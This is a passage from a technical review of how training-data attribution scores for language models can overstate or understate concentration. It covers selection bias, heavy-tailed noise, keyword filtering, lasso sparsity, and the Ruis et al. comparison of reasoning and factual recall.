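The fraction of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences is often written h². *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) uses the same factor for AI systems that repeatedly choose the best of K proposed changes. It gives the expected overstatement as (1 − h²) · s · κ, where s is the standard deviation of the measured effects and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal values. For five million documents, κ is 5.2, so the top score is about 5.2 s. Of that, 2.6 s is real if h² is 0.5, and about 0.5 s is real if h² is 0.1.

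### Heavy-tailed influence and heavy-tailed noise

Multiplying every score by the same factor is correct when influence and noise are both normal, but it is wrong when only one of them is. If the noise is normal but influence can have any distribution, a standard result called Tweedie's formula gives

E[θ | x] = x + σ² · d ln m(x)/dx,

where m is the density of the measured scores. If m falls off as x^(−α), the derivative is −α/x and the expected influence is x − ασ²/x. The correction gets smaller as the score rises, so the very highest scores are almost entirely real.

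If instead influence is normal with variance τ² and the noise has the heavy tail, the same formula gives the expected noise. Subtracting that from the score x leaves an expected influence of ατ²/x. This falls as the score rises, so the top document is a worse choice than one further down the ranking.

When influence and noise both have power-law tails with the same exponent α, a very high score usually comes almost entirely from one of them, rather than from moderately large amounts of both. If the noise is half the size of the influence and α = 3, about one in five of the top documents is there because of noise.

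The table shows the expected influence for two scores when α = 3 and the normal components have a standard deviation of 1. (The values for power laws are approximate, and no cited paper calculates them.)

| True influence | Noise | Expected influence at a score of 5 | Expected influence at a score of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 2.5 | 5 |
| Power law | Normal | 4.4 | 9.7 |
| Normal | Power law | 0.6 | 0.3 |
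| Power law | Power law of equal size | 2.5 (usually near 0 or 5) | 5 (usually near 0 or 10) |

The cases in the second and third rows would produce the same power law in the measured scores, so researchers can't tell from a good fit to the top 500 whether those documents are influential. They need a second, independent measurement.

Noise can also hide concentration, because it adds to the denominator of a top-k share. Suppose that 1% of documents have an influence of 1 and the rest have none, so the top 1% really holds everything. With normal noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1, the measured share of the top 1% drops to about 20%. With a standard deviation of 1, it drops to 6.7%, the same as if no document had any influence. Half of the irrelevant documents get positive scores by chance, and there are so many of them that their small scores add up to more than the real influence.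 The low end of the range that Grosse and colleagues report, 12%, could therefore come from a query whose influence is highly concentrated. (This calculation doesn't appear in their paper either.)

### Evidence of training noise

Early evidence on training noise came from small image classifiers. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) compared models trained with and without each image, measuring the change in loss on every test image. The training sets had 150 handwritten digits or 500 photographs. Each comparison used ten training runs and the last five checkpoints of each, and tested whether the average change could be distinguished from the variation between models. A high p-value means that the average change is small relative to that variation.

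| What varied between runs | Retraining, digits | Retraining, photographs | Influence functions, digits | Influence functions, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | 0.331 | 0.692 | 0.352 | 0.575 |
| Batch composition | 0.025 | 0.487 | 0.000 | 0.484 |

These figures are averages over all pairs of training and test images. Starting parameters caused more noise than batch composition, and larger models were noisier. On the digits, when only the batches varied, the average p-value for retraining rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.786 for a vision transformer. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that noise often obscures the influence of a single image, but they found a few pairs with a consistent effect.

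The p-values would average 0.5 if removing an image had no effect and the runs were independent. The averages above 0.5 probably arise because each model trained without an image starts from the same parameters as a model trained on all the images, so the two end up very similar. The test then compares a small effect within these matched pairs with the much larger variation between pairs. This supports the conclusion about noise, but it also means that matched comparisons could detect effects that this test misses.

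Gradient cosines gave much lower p-values than retraining did, at 0.003 for the digits and 0.356 for the photographs when the starting parameters varied. The researchers call this overconfidence. Stable scores can still be inaccurate, because an estimator can repeat the same mistake on every model.

In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of the first two images of one class. Influence functions, TRAK and TracIn (which adds up gradient products over checkpoints) gave one of these images a high score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later.

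The f-INE method measures influence by how easily one can tell models trained with a document from models trained without it. Suppose that removing one document always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. The average effect is the same, but only the first is reliable. f-INE needs only one training run to estimate the separation between the distributions of models trained with and without a document.

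f-INE was tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on instructions that included 50 biased examples about each of two topics. Across three random seeds, its scores varied 64% less relative to their average than those of LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities. For one topic, more than 60% of the biased examples ranked in the top fifth of f-INE's scores, compared with 44% for LESS. However, three seeds are very few for estimating variability, and f-INE reports the largest separation over many possible thresholds, which introduces its own winner's curse.

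Mlodozeniec and colleagues go further and redefine a document's influence as the change it causes in the distribution of outputs over training runs, a framework they call distributional training data attribution. The change can be measured as a shift in the mean, a shift in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a simple regression example, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another changed the average modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain, so a ranking by average influence would miss the second point.

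They point out that it takes many runs to detect the change from a single document, because the change is so small. If the standard deviation between runs is s and the document's effect is δ, an effect of two standard errors requires about 8(s/δ)² independent runs with the document and as many without it. For a variation of 1 nat and an effect of 0.1 nats, that means 800 runs of each kind. (This is a standard sample-size calculation, not one from their paper.)

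The top of a ranking can change even when the overall pattern is stable. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compared weights for 75 model features across different samples of 2,000 prompts. The full sets of weights were similar, with cosines around 0.8, but the overlap between the top five features ranged from 0.25 to 0.67. That comparison used weights on features rather than scores for documents, and a ranking of five million documents has far more near-ties.

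### Suspicious documents at the top

Grosse and colleagues flagged sequences as spurious when almost all their influence came from a few tokens, because such sequences often seemed irrelevant to the query. They say it is still unclear whether these reflect an error in the algorithm or a real pattern of influence.

They describe this filter as a rule for choosing which sequences to show, and don't mention applying it to the power-law fits or the shares of total influence. One spurious document would hardly affect a fitted exponent. In a list of 500 scores with an exponent of 2.28, removing the top one raises the exponent by about 0.01. Removing the top 50 raises it to about 2.7, and removing the top 100 raises it above 3, where the variance becomes finite. So the claim of infinite variance would survive a few errors, but not if a fifth of the list were spurious and those documents were all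 at the top. (No cited paper makes this calculation.)

Ruis and colleagues also leave open whether the lunar-eclipse page ranked first for a slope calculation because of noise or real influence. A page full of dates and times might, for instance, affect how the model handles numbers in general.

Noise could help explain why influence was more concentrated for reasoning than for factual questions in their 35-billion-parameter model. They doubt this because they would expect noise to appear equally everywhere. But they also found that documents usually have less influence per nat on reasoning questions, so the same amount of noise would make up a larger part of those scores. If the noise has a heavy tail, it could make the reasoning rankings steeper even if it were identical for every query.

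One could test a suspicious document directly by training on it and checking whether the completion becomes more likely. Neither study reports doing this for its suspicious documents.

### Corrections and their limits

The most common remedy is to average scores over an ensemble of models. According to *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (2024), averaging over tens of independently trained models significantly improves gradient-based methods. *TRAK* (2023) trains each model on a different random subset of the data, so its scores describe average influence over many possible training sets.

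Training tens of large language models just to study influence takes far too much compute. Researchers can build an ensemble with less compute by using random dropout masks to switch off parts of one model, or by lightly fine-tuning that model several times. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes another option, sampling parameters from the last steps of a single training run. These methods all stay close to one trained model, so they can't capture the noise from starting parameters, which was the larger source of noise in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues.

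Averaging scores across models can also make influence look less concentrated than it is in each model. Suppose ten models each get 40% of their influence from a single document, and the document is different for each model. In the average, each of these documents has about 4% of the influence. That figure correctly describes the training procedure, but it doesn't show that influence is diffuse in any of the ten models.

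A second remedy is to rank the documents with one set of models and measure their influence with another. If the errors of the two sets are independent, the second measurement is unbiased for the selected documents, because its noise didn't affect which documents were selected. Berman and colleagues compared cross-fitting, a version of this method, with other corrections in simulated experiments. Cross-fitting worked best when the candidates were similar, and the uncorrected estimate worked best when they differed a lot. When the differences were moderate, resampling methods often had a low average squared error.

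A limited version would be practical for influence scores. Researchers could fit the curvature again on different text and rescore only the top 50,000 of five million documents, plus a random sample to estimate the total. If the random sample were of similar size, the extra gradients would be only a few percent of those in the original scan. This would remove the selection bias caused by the curvature fit, but not the bias caused by training noise or by approximation errors that both fits share. The total would still be too high, because discarding negative scores makes noise look like positive influence.

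Empirical-Bayes shrinkage uses the whole set of scores to estimate how true influence is distributed, and then adjusts each score accordingly. Five million scores are enough to estimate that distribution, but the method also needs the size of the noise for each document, which a single scan doesn't provide. If longer gradients have more noise, two documents with the same score but gradients of different lengths need different corrections.

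The simplest way to get valid confidence intervals for the top-scoring documents is to widen every interval until all five million are likely to be correct at once. With normal noise, 95% confidence requires each interval to extend 5.7 standard deviations either way, instead of the usual 1.96. Zrnic and Fithian developed a narrower interval for the top document that ignores documents too far behind to have had a realistic chance of ranking first. When the top document is far ahead, the interval is almost as narrow as if there had been no selection. The method also works for the top k documents and allows any dependence between errors, but it needs a reliable limit on how large the errors can be. The interval covers the average score that repeated estimates would give, which can still differ from the true influence because of approximation error.

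Researchers already use such corrections in other work on language models. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) resamples benchmark tasks and ranks the models again, and in one case estimates that a winning score was 0.9 percentage points too high. Resampling is easy with benchmarks because each score is an average over many tasks. To do the same for an influence score, researchers must first create a set of repeated measurements.

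To test for excessive influence in linear regression, Konrad and Kuschnig remove the most influential set of data points, divide the remaining data into blocks, and find the maximum influence in each block. They then fit an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. The distribution is Fréchet, which has a heavy tail, if the set has a fixed size and the data are heavy-tailed. Otherwise it is Gumbel, whose tail falls off exponentially. The p-value is the probability that the fitted distribution gives a maximum at least as large as the observed one.

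Their results show that a large influence need not be excessive. In a dataset on adult incomes, removing the most influential 1% of points could raise a coefficient from 0.062 to 0.099 or lower it to 0.021, but neither change was unusual under the test. In data on house prices, however, six of 506 observations had excessive influence (p = 0.001).

Even if someone extended the test to language models, it would not separate influence from error. It compares the largest value with the tail of the others, so if the errors have a heavy tail, a huge error at the top would not stand out.

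None of the published concentration figures for language models discussed here includes any of these corrections. Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. both calculated their shares from uncorrected scores, without error bars for individual documents.

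## What the choice of documents and sparse regression build in

A measurement of concentration covers only the candidate documents, which researchers sample at random or filter for words shared with the query. Some methods retrain the model many times and estimate influence by regression, with a penalty that sets many scores to zero. Any of these choices can make influence look more or less concentrated than it is.

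### Filtering by word overlap

TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. In the version that Anthropic's 2023 study used, each query token that appears in a document adds

ln(1 + (C − c + 0.5)/(c + 0.5))

to the document's score, where C is the number of documents and c is the number that contain the token. Among five million documents, a token found in 50 of them adds 11.5, and a token found in half of them adds 0.69. BM25, the standard form in search engines, also counts repeated mentions and corrects for document length. Repetition has diminishing returns, so with common settings ten mentions count about twice as much as one.

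The 2023 study computed influence only for the 10,000 highest-ranked sequences for each query. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* uses far fewer candidates to trace a model's stated confidence in an answer. From each training corpus, it uses BM25 to retrieve ten documents that match the question and answer (content-related) and ten that match the confidence statement (confidence-related). With so few candidates, even which group appears more influential depends on whether the comparison uses the maximum or the average. For one 13-billion-parameter model, the most influential document was usually confidence-related, but the content-related documents had more influence on average.

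A filter removes documents from both the numerator and the denominator of a top-k share. Suppose that 100 documents each have an influence of 0.04 nats on a query, about 10,000 others share words with the query and have 0.0001 nats each, and 2.5 million more share no words and have 0.000002 nats each. The filter keeps the 10,000 documents that share words. The result depends on how many of the top 100 are among them. (The example is invented.)

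| | Full scan | Filtered, 50 of the top 100 share words | Filtered, 10 of the top 100 share words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of the 100 highest-scoring documents | 4.0 nats | 2.0 nats | 0.4 nats |
| Total positive influence | 10.0 nats | 3.0 nats | 1.4 nats |
| Share of the 100 highest-scoring documents | 40% | 67% | 29% |

In the middle column, the filter removes half of the numerator but 70% of the denominator, so influence looks more concentrated than it is. In the last column, the filter drops most of the influential documents because they are related to the query only by theme, so influence looks more diffuse. The direction of the error depends on the query, so comparing filtered shares for factual and abstract questions is risky. Similarly, according to the 2023 study, if two queries have different influential sequences, the reason may be different patterns of influence or just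 different matches in the filter.

For most queries, by that study's estimate, an unfiltered scan needs about five million sequences to match the filter's top ten. The filter needed 10,000, so it was about 500 times as efficient as random sampling. But ten in five million is also 4,000 in a corpus of two billion sequences, or about a trillion tokens. If the filter searched a corpus of that size, it found ten sequences out of 4,000 with comparable or higher scores. (This calculation is not in the study, and it relies on the study's fitted power laws.)

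Chang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that word overlap and influence differ. On C4, BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact (mean reciprocal rank 0.687 against 0.338). But one training step on a passage from BM25's top ten raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.83% on average, compared with 2.11% for TrackStar's. Even Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact raised it by less than the Wikipedia sentences TrackStar chose (0.52% against 0.90%). A filter that keeps 10,000 documents may still include many influential ones, but it favors documents that mention the answer over documents that affect the model.

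### Small candidate sets hide errors

Filtering can also make an estimator look more accurate than it is. Chang and colleagues repeated an earlier test of TRAK with 300 distractors (sentences that do not state the fact) per query, and TRAK reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401. With all 19.6 million sentences as candidates, this fell to 0.001. They attribute most of the failure to the lack of unit normalization and to the output function whose gradients TRAK uses.

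The number of candidates alone can cause such a drop. Suppose the correct sentence scores higher than 99.5% of the distractors. With 300 distractors, one or two rank above it. With 19.6 million, about 98,000 do, even though the scores are just as accurate. A top-k share from the larger set would then measure almost nothing but errors. Success on a few hundred candidates is therefore weak evidence that a method can identify the top 500 of five million.

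### From a sample to the whole corpus

Random sampling avoids the bias toward shared words, but it usually misses the most influential documents. A sample of one document in 200 has a 0.5% chance of including the most influential document in the corpus and about a 5% chance of including at least one of the top ten.

How much higher the missing scores are depends on the tail. The table applies the power-law growth rate for the largest score, n^(1/(α−1)), which *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives in full, to a corpus 200 times the size of the scan, or about a billion documents for a scan of five million. It assumes that the highest score in the scan is 0.1 nats. (No cited paper makes these calculations.)

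| Density exponent α | Growth of the largest score | Largest score in the corpus | Expected documents above 1 nat | Largest score with an exponential cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 124-fold | 12 nats | 16 | 0.58 nats |
| 2.57 | 29-fold | 2.9 nats | 5 | 0.44 nats |
| 3.8 | 6.6-fold | 0.66 nats | 0.3 | 0.29 nats |

The first two exponents are from the 2023 study, and the third lies between the two values that the slopes measured by Ruis and colleagues imply. With α = 3.8, the claim that no single document matters much survives the extrapolation, since 0.66 nats is little more than 1% of a 50-nat completion. With α = 2.1, as in the earlier extrapolation with 2.28, it does not. The top document alone would add 12 nats, and some 16 documents would each add more than 1 nat. The same scan, with no score above 0.1, is compatible with both. (If the study's exponents are cumulative, 2.1 corresponds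 to a density exponent of 3.1, and the growth is only 12-fold.)

The power law must end somewhere, because no document can raise a completion's probability above one. *Theory of Financial Risk* contrasts power-law tails with exponential ones, in which the largest value grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. In the last column of the table, the scores are assumed to follow the power law up to 0.1 nats and then fall off exponentially, at a rate that matches the power law at that point. The largest score is then below 0.6 nats for all three exponents. A scan can't show whether there is such a cutoff just above its highest score, so the strongest argument against the 12-nat document is that it seems implausible.

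Duplicates change the extrapolation too. Suppose each text appears four times in the corpus and its copies have equal scores. A small random sample contains almost no repeats, so moving to the full corpus multiplies the number of different texts by 50 instead of 200. With α = 2.1, the largest score then grows 35-fold instead of 124-fold. Duplicates also make a text's total contribution larger than the score of any one copy. If a passage has 200 copies with scores of 0.05 nats each, a scan of one document in 200 typically finds only one of them, although together they contribute 10 nats.

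### Sparse regression on retrained models

Influence functions use one trained model. The alternative is to train many models on different parts of the data and observe how the output changes. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used this approach to predict a model's output from a list of the training examples it received. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, they trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the photographs. For each test image, they recorded how strongly every classifier preferred the correct class to the best alternative. They then fitted one weight per training image by minimizing

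(1/m) Σ (w·sᵢ − fᵢ)² + λ Σ |wⱼ|.

Here m is the number of training runs, fᵢ is the output of run i, and sᵢ lists which images that run included. The second term is an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights. Regression with this penalty is called the lasso. Ilyas and colleagues describe the penalty as a "sparsity prior", since one would expect a prediction not to depend on every training example. They chose λ separately for each test image, using the value that best predicted the outputs of models left out of the fit.

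To see what the penalty does, code each document as +1 if a run includes it and −1 if not, and suppose that these inputs are uncorrelated. The squared error is then a constant plus Σ(wⱼ − bⱼ)², where bⱼ is the weight that regression without a penalty would give. Each weight can be found separately by minimizing

(wⱼ − bⱼ)² + λ|wⱼ|.

For positive wⱼ, setting the derivative to zero gives wⱼ = bⱼ − λ/2. If bⱼ is between −λ/2 and λ/2, the minimum is at exactly zero. The penalty therefore moves every weight toward zero by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 in magnitude to zero, which is called soft-thresholding. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) proves a similar result for subsets that include each example independently. Without a penalty, the best weights correspond to the examples' average effects, and the L1 penalty sets the small ones to zero.

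Soft-thresholding can make diffuse influence look concentrated. Suppose that 1,000 documents each have a true weight of 0.01, and that the estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. With a threshold of 0.03, a document keeps a positive weight only if its error is more than two standard deviations above zero, which happens for 2.3% of them. About 23 documents then appear to have all the influence, and the effective number N₂ is about 12 instead of 1,000. The 23 are no more influential than the others. They just had the largest positive errors. (No cited paper works through this example.)

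The number of training runs can also limit how many documents receive a nonzero weight. *On the generic uniform uniqueness of the LASSO estimator* (2011) proves that, if the inputs satisfy a condition called general position, the lasso has a unique solution with no more nonzero weights than observations, which here are training runs. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) reviews results showing that the solution is also unique, with probability one, when the inputs come from a continuous distribution. This guarantee does not cover inputs that record only whether each document was included, because they take just two values. For example, if two documents always appear in the same subsets, the regression can divide the weight between them in any way. But there is always at least one solution with no more nonzero weights than training runs.

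The limit has no effect for CIFAR-10, because there were six times as many runs as images, but it would determine the result for a language model. With 1,000 runs and two billion documents, at most 0.00005% of the documents could have a nonzero weight in such a solution, however diffuse the influence really was.

### Whether cross-validation answers the charge of circularity

*TRAK* computes its scores from gradients, without this kind of regression, but soft-thresholds them in its last step. The paper calls this a common way to remove noise when the underlying signal is known to be sparse, and cites the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that each test example depends on only a few training examples. That finding came from a regression with a sparsity penalty, so *TRAK* justifies making its scores sparse by citing scores that were themselves produced by assuming sparsity.

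The step keeps the remaining documents in the same order but changes their shares. In the earlier graded list of ten scores (40, 20, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2), subtracting a threshold of 5 leaves 35, 15, 5, 3 and 1. The top document's share rises from 40% to 59%, and N₂ falls from 4.4 to 2.3.

Neither *TRAK* nor the datamodels fix the amount of sparsity in advance. *TRAK* chooses the threshold that best predicts the outputs of models trained on subsets of the data, and the datamodels use a similar check. If influence were diffuse, removing small scores would make the predictions worse, so cross-validation would select a low threshold.

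In the example of 1,000 equal documents, the best threshold for prediction is about 0.008, which keeps around 600 documents. Cross-validation would reject the threshold of 0.03 because it gives about 40% more prediction error, not counting the error that no set of weights could avoid.

But the reply fails when the small effects are well below the noise. Keep the errors at 0.01, and suppose that ten documents have a weight of 0.1 and 50,000 have a weight of 0.001. The ten account for only 2% of the total weight (1 out of 51). The best threshold for prediction is now about 0.03, which leaves the ten with 0.07 each and removes almost all the others. Of the 50,000, about 90 keep a positive weight, mostly because of large errors. The ten documents now appear to have 72% of the positive influence. (These figures follow from the standard formula for the error of soft-thresholding, and no cited paper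 calculates them.)

Cross-validation chooses the high threshold because prediction error depends on squared weights. The ten documents contribute 0.1 to the variance of the output (10 × 0.1²) and the 50,000 contribute 0.05 (50,000 × 0.001²), so a model that omits the small effects captures two thirds of the predictable variance. A top-k share depends on the unsquared weights, and the small effects make up 98% of their total. Cross-validation can therefore confirm that a few documents have unusually large effects, but not that the remaining documents have little combined influence, which any claim about concentration also requires.

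The evidence from Ilyas and colleagues is still stronger than the charge of circularity suggests, because they used enough runs to keep the errors small. Studies of language models involve far more documents and can use far fewer runs, so they are closer to the second example.

### Methods that need sparsity to work

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) state the assumption openly in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*. Their method estimates a data point's average marginal effect, the average change in the output when the point is added to random subsets of different sizes. They vary the size because adding one point to the full training set often changes nothing. In one experiment with deliberately corrupted data, the corrupted points caused a wrong prediction, and removing up to half of the training set at random did not change it.

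Lin and colleagues fit the effects with the lasso, choose the penalty by cross-validation, and assume that only k of the N data points have a nonzero effect, with k much smaller than N. A weaker version requires only that a few points give a good approximation. The number of training runs needed then grows in proportion to k log N. Leaving out the constant factor, k = 50 and two billion documents would require about 1,100 runs, but k = 1,000,000 would require about 21 million. The method is therefore practical only if influence is concentrated, and a feasible number of runs can't show that it is. This matters little for the uses they have in mind, such as finding corrupted data, where the number of points responsible is small.

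*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language model pretraining. It avoids retraining by fitting small add-on components to a finished model. Each component shifts the model's outputs roughly as further training on one subset of the data would, and the fitting procedure also pushes these shifts to add up linearly. To trace an output, *STRIDE* measures how each component changes the output's probability and uses the lasso to assign the changes to individual documents. The largest setting has 1,000 subsets and 11.4 million documents.

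Dagli and colleagues report a median of 53 to 56 documents with nonzero scores for models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. The training data grew almost sevenfold over that range, from 2.7 to 18.2 billion tokens, so the nearly constant number is easier to explain if the method determines it than if it measures influence. They write that the penalty "enforced" the sparsity, and they justified the number of subsets with a formula that assumes about 50 influential documents. Their proof that the method recovers the correct scores applies only if influence is already that sparse and exactly additive.

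The results for fine-tuned models are very different. Their median counts range from 16,732 to 80,672, though these experiments used only 5 to 100 subsets. These counts are hundreds or thousands of times the limit for a unique lasso solution. The highest comes from a dataset of 251,963 examples and five subsets. Five subsets allow at most 32 patterns of membership, so the measurements can't distinguish most of the examples from one another. The reported Gini coefficient of 0.118 for this dataset can't describe the full list of scores, because 68% of them are zero, which would make the coefficient at least 0.68.

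The paper supports its sparsity assumption with a test on small image models, in which the influence scores were concentrated. But those scores came from the same lasso procedure, so they would look concentrated even if influence were not. Predictive accuracy is better, though limited, evidence. For the pretrained language models, the predicted effects of training on a subset had an average rank correlation of 0.16 to 0.18 with the actual effects. This was higher than for any competing method tested, which suggests that the scores contain real information. But there could still be considerable influence that the 50 or so documents do not capture.

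### Checks for built-in concentration

A study can test for most of these problems with little extra computation. The simplest check for a regression is to vary the penalty and report the number of nonzero scores, the top-k share and the predictive accuracy at each value. If halving the penalty doubles the number of influential documents but hardly changes the accuracy, the data do not determine that number. Repeating the fit with half the training runs would show whether the number depends on the runs.

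Comparing the lasso with ridge regression can reveal whether some documents stand out. Ridge regression penalizes squared weights, and when the inputs are uncorrelated it shrinks them all by the same factor, so it never sets a weight to zero. Its avoidable prediction error is about 30% lower than the best lasso's in the example with 1,000 equal documents, but more than twice the lasso's in the example with ten large effects. The comparison can't give the correct share of influence, because ridge regression keeps the noise in all the small weights. In the second example, ridge regression would assign the ten documents about 0.4% of the positive influence and the lasso would assign them 72%, while the true figure is 2%.

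For filtered scans, researchers can score a random sample of the rejected documents and scale up the result to estimate the missing part of the denominator. In the first filtering example, a 1% sample of the rejected documents would measure the combined influence of the 2.5 million weak ones well, but it would include, on average, only 0.5 of the 50 strong documents that the filter missed. Researchers would need a larger sample or a fitted tail to estimate the strong documents' contribution.

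The most informative check is to plant a diffuse effect of known size. For a regression, this requires no new training. The researcher picks 10,000 documents at random, adds 0.001 to each run's recorded output for every one of them in that run's subset, and refits the weights. If only a few of the 10,000 receive nonzero scores, the method can't detect diffuse influence of that size, and a short list of influential documents is no evidence against such influence. Testing an influence function this way takes more work, because the planted documents have to be in the training data. A small model would be enough, trained once with an invented fact in ten documents and once with faint hints of it spread over 10,000.

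## Factual recall compared with reasoning

Ruis and colleagues found that single documents have less influence on a model's reasoning than on its factual recall, but that influence on reasoning is, if anything, slightly more concentrated. They had expected factual recall to depend on the few documents that state the fact, and calculation to draw a little from many documents.

### Questions and controls

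The study used two Command R models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions. Half of the reasoning questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. The other half were two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model and linear equations such as 5x + 21 = 91 for the larger one. Ruis and colleagues chose reasoning tasks on which the models were right at least 80% of the time, and factual questions that each model got right half the time.

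The scores cover the whole completion, which for reasoning questions includes every step the model wrote out. Instruction-tuned versions of the models wrote the completions, but the document gradients and the curvature came from the base models, so the scores do not account for anything the models learned in fine-tuning.

Each model also answered 20 control questions that look like the others but require neither recall nor reasoning. One states that a line has a slope of −22 and then asks for its slope. Another gives the height of a mountain on an invented planet and then asks for the height.

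### Strength of influence

For most factual questions, the documents in any given top percentage of the ranking have more influence per nat than those in the same percentage for reasoning questions. Influence at a given rank also varies more among factual questions than among reasoning questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that, when reasoning, the models rely less on each document and draw on a more general set.

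These results concern the size of the scores, not their concentration. Suppose the total positive influence on a factual answer is 10 units per nat, with 5% of it coming from the top 1% of documents, and the total on a reasoning answer is 4 units per nat, with 6% coming from the top 1%. The top documents then contribute more to the factual answer (0.5 units compared with 0.24), but influence on the reasoning answer is more concentrated.

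Influence was also stronger and more variable for the control questions than for the reasoning questions. The control questions require no factual recall, so recall can't be the only reason influence scores are higher for factual questions.

The length of the completions may explain part of the difference. A factual answer is typically a sentence or two, while a worked solution is many lines long. If a document raises the log-probability of some tokens and lowers that of others roughly at random, its total effect grows with the square root of the number of tokens, while the completion's information content grows in proportion to that number. A completion nine times as long would then have a third of the influence per nat, and averaging over more tokens would also reduce the variation between questions. This calculation is not in the paper. Comparing completions of equal length would show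 how much of the difference remains.

### Documents shared between questions

Ruis and colleagues also correlated the scores of all five million documents between pairs of questions. They then counted the pairs within a group that had a higher correlation than any pair made up of one question from the group and one from outside it.

| Questions | Model | Pairs above the threshold | Highest correlation |
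|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 | 0.96 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 | 0.95 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 | 0.88 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7B | 84 of 190 | 0.96 |
| Facts | 7B | 5 of 780 | 0.63 |
| Facts | 35B | 0 of 780 | – |

A document that helps with one slope question tends to help with others, while different factual questions mostly depend on different documents. The researchers interpret this as a sign of procedural knowledge, meaning knowledge of how to carry out a calculation whatever the numbers. For linear equations, however, they think more superficial similarities explain most of the correlation.

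Formatting contributes to the other correlations too. Two slope solutions that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. Another pair, with the same answer but fewer line breaks in one solution, had a correlation of 0.55. The highest correlation between two facts, 0.63, was between the chemical symbol for gold and the name of a housefly larva. Both answers were short and put the key word in quotation marks.

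Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated format from content by writing the questions of five benchmarks, including arithmetic word problems and trivia, in seven answer formats, such as true/false and multiple choice. The adjusted cosine between gradients was about 0.4 for different benchmarks in similar formats and about zero for the same benchmark in dissimilar formats. The pattern held from early pretraining checkpoints onward and across model families.

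This matters because the correlation between two questions' scores depends mainly on the questions' gradients. If the curvature correction were exact, the correlation would roughly equal the cosine between the two corrected gradients, though neither paper makes this calculation. So a high correlation could come from a shared layout as easily as from a shared procedure. But Kim and colleagues did not correct for curvature and studied fine-tuning examples, so their numbers may not carry over to pretraining.

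The control questions only partly address this problem. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a control about slopes had an average correlation of 0.05 with the real slope questions, compared with 0.32 among the real ones. But the controls resemble the real questions more in the wording of the prompts than in the layout of the solutions, and the scores measure influence on the solutions. A better control would use solutions of the same length and format, but to a different kind of problem.

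Even a perfect correlation would show only that two questions depend on the same documents. Those documents could number ten or ten million.

### Concentration within each ranking

Ruis and colleagues measured concentration by the slopes of the rank plots for the top 500 documents, where a steeper slope means a heavier tail. The table gives the average slopes with their reported spreads. We calculated the exponents ourselves, using α = 1 + 1/|slope|.

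| Model and answers | Reasoning slope | Factual slope | p-value of the difference | Reasoning α | Factual α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correct | −0.36 ± 0.03 | −0.34 ± 0.03 | Below 0.1 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| 7B, incorrect | −0.33 ± 0.02 | −0.34 ± 0.04 | Not significant | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 35B, correct | −0.36 ± 0.04 | −0.32 ± 0.05 | Below 0.05 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 35B, incorrect | −0.38 ± 0.04 | −0.34 ± 0.04 | Below 0.1 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

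For the larger model, influence is slightly more concentrated for reasoning than for factual recall, whether or not the answer is correct. For the smaller model, the difference disappears when correct and incorrect answers are combined. Only one of the four comparisons is significant at the usual 0.05 level, and that result probably overstates the evidence because the test treats every question as independent. The 20 slope questions are almost identical except for their numbers, so each model was effectively tested on only two reasoning tasks.

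The difference is also small in practical terms. With a slope of −0.36, the top ten documents hold about 7.3% of the influence of the top 500. With a slope of −0.32, they hold 6.3%. (If all 500 were equal, the figure would be 2%.)

These exponents are all well above the 2.1 to 2.57 that Grosse and colleagues gave for three queries. At exponents of 3.6 to 4.1, the variance is finite and the top score is seven to eleven times the 500th, compared with 52 to 284 times for the three queries. The comparison is uneven because the three exponents describe individual queries with especially heavy tails, while the slopes above are averages over many questions. The other queries in the 2023 study typically had infinite third or fourth moments, which implies exponents of up to 4 or 5, a range that overlaps with the newer results.

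The two studies also differ in their models, their fitting methods and the kinds of completion they traced. If the 2023 exponents are cumulative, they correspond to density exponents of 3.1 to 3.57, which nearly closes the gap between the two studies' results.

For both kinds of question, influence is not very concentrated outside the extreme tail. The top 5% of documents with positive influence account for only 20% of the positive total, which is the share an exponential distribution would give them. If the exponential shape holds for documents ranked below the 500th and the measured slopes hold for those ranked above it, the top 500 account for only 0.2% to 0.3% of the positive influence. (This is also our own calculation.) Reading those 500 can show what the most influential text looks like, but more than 99% of the positive influence comes from lower-ranked documents.

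### Answers among the top documents

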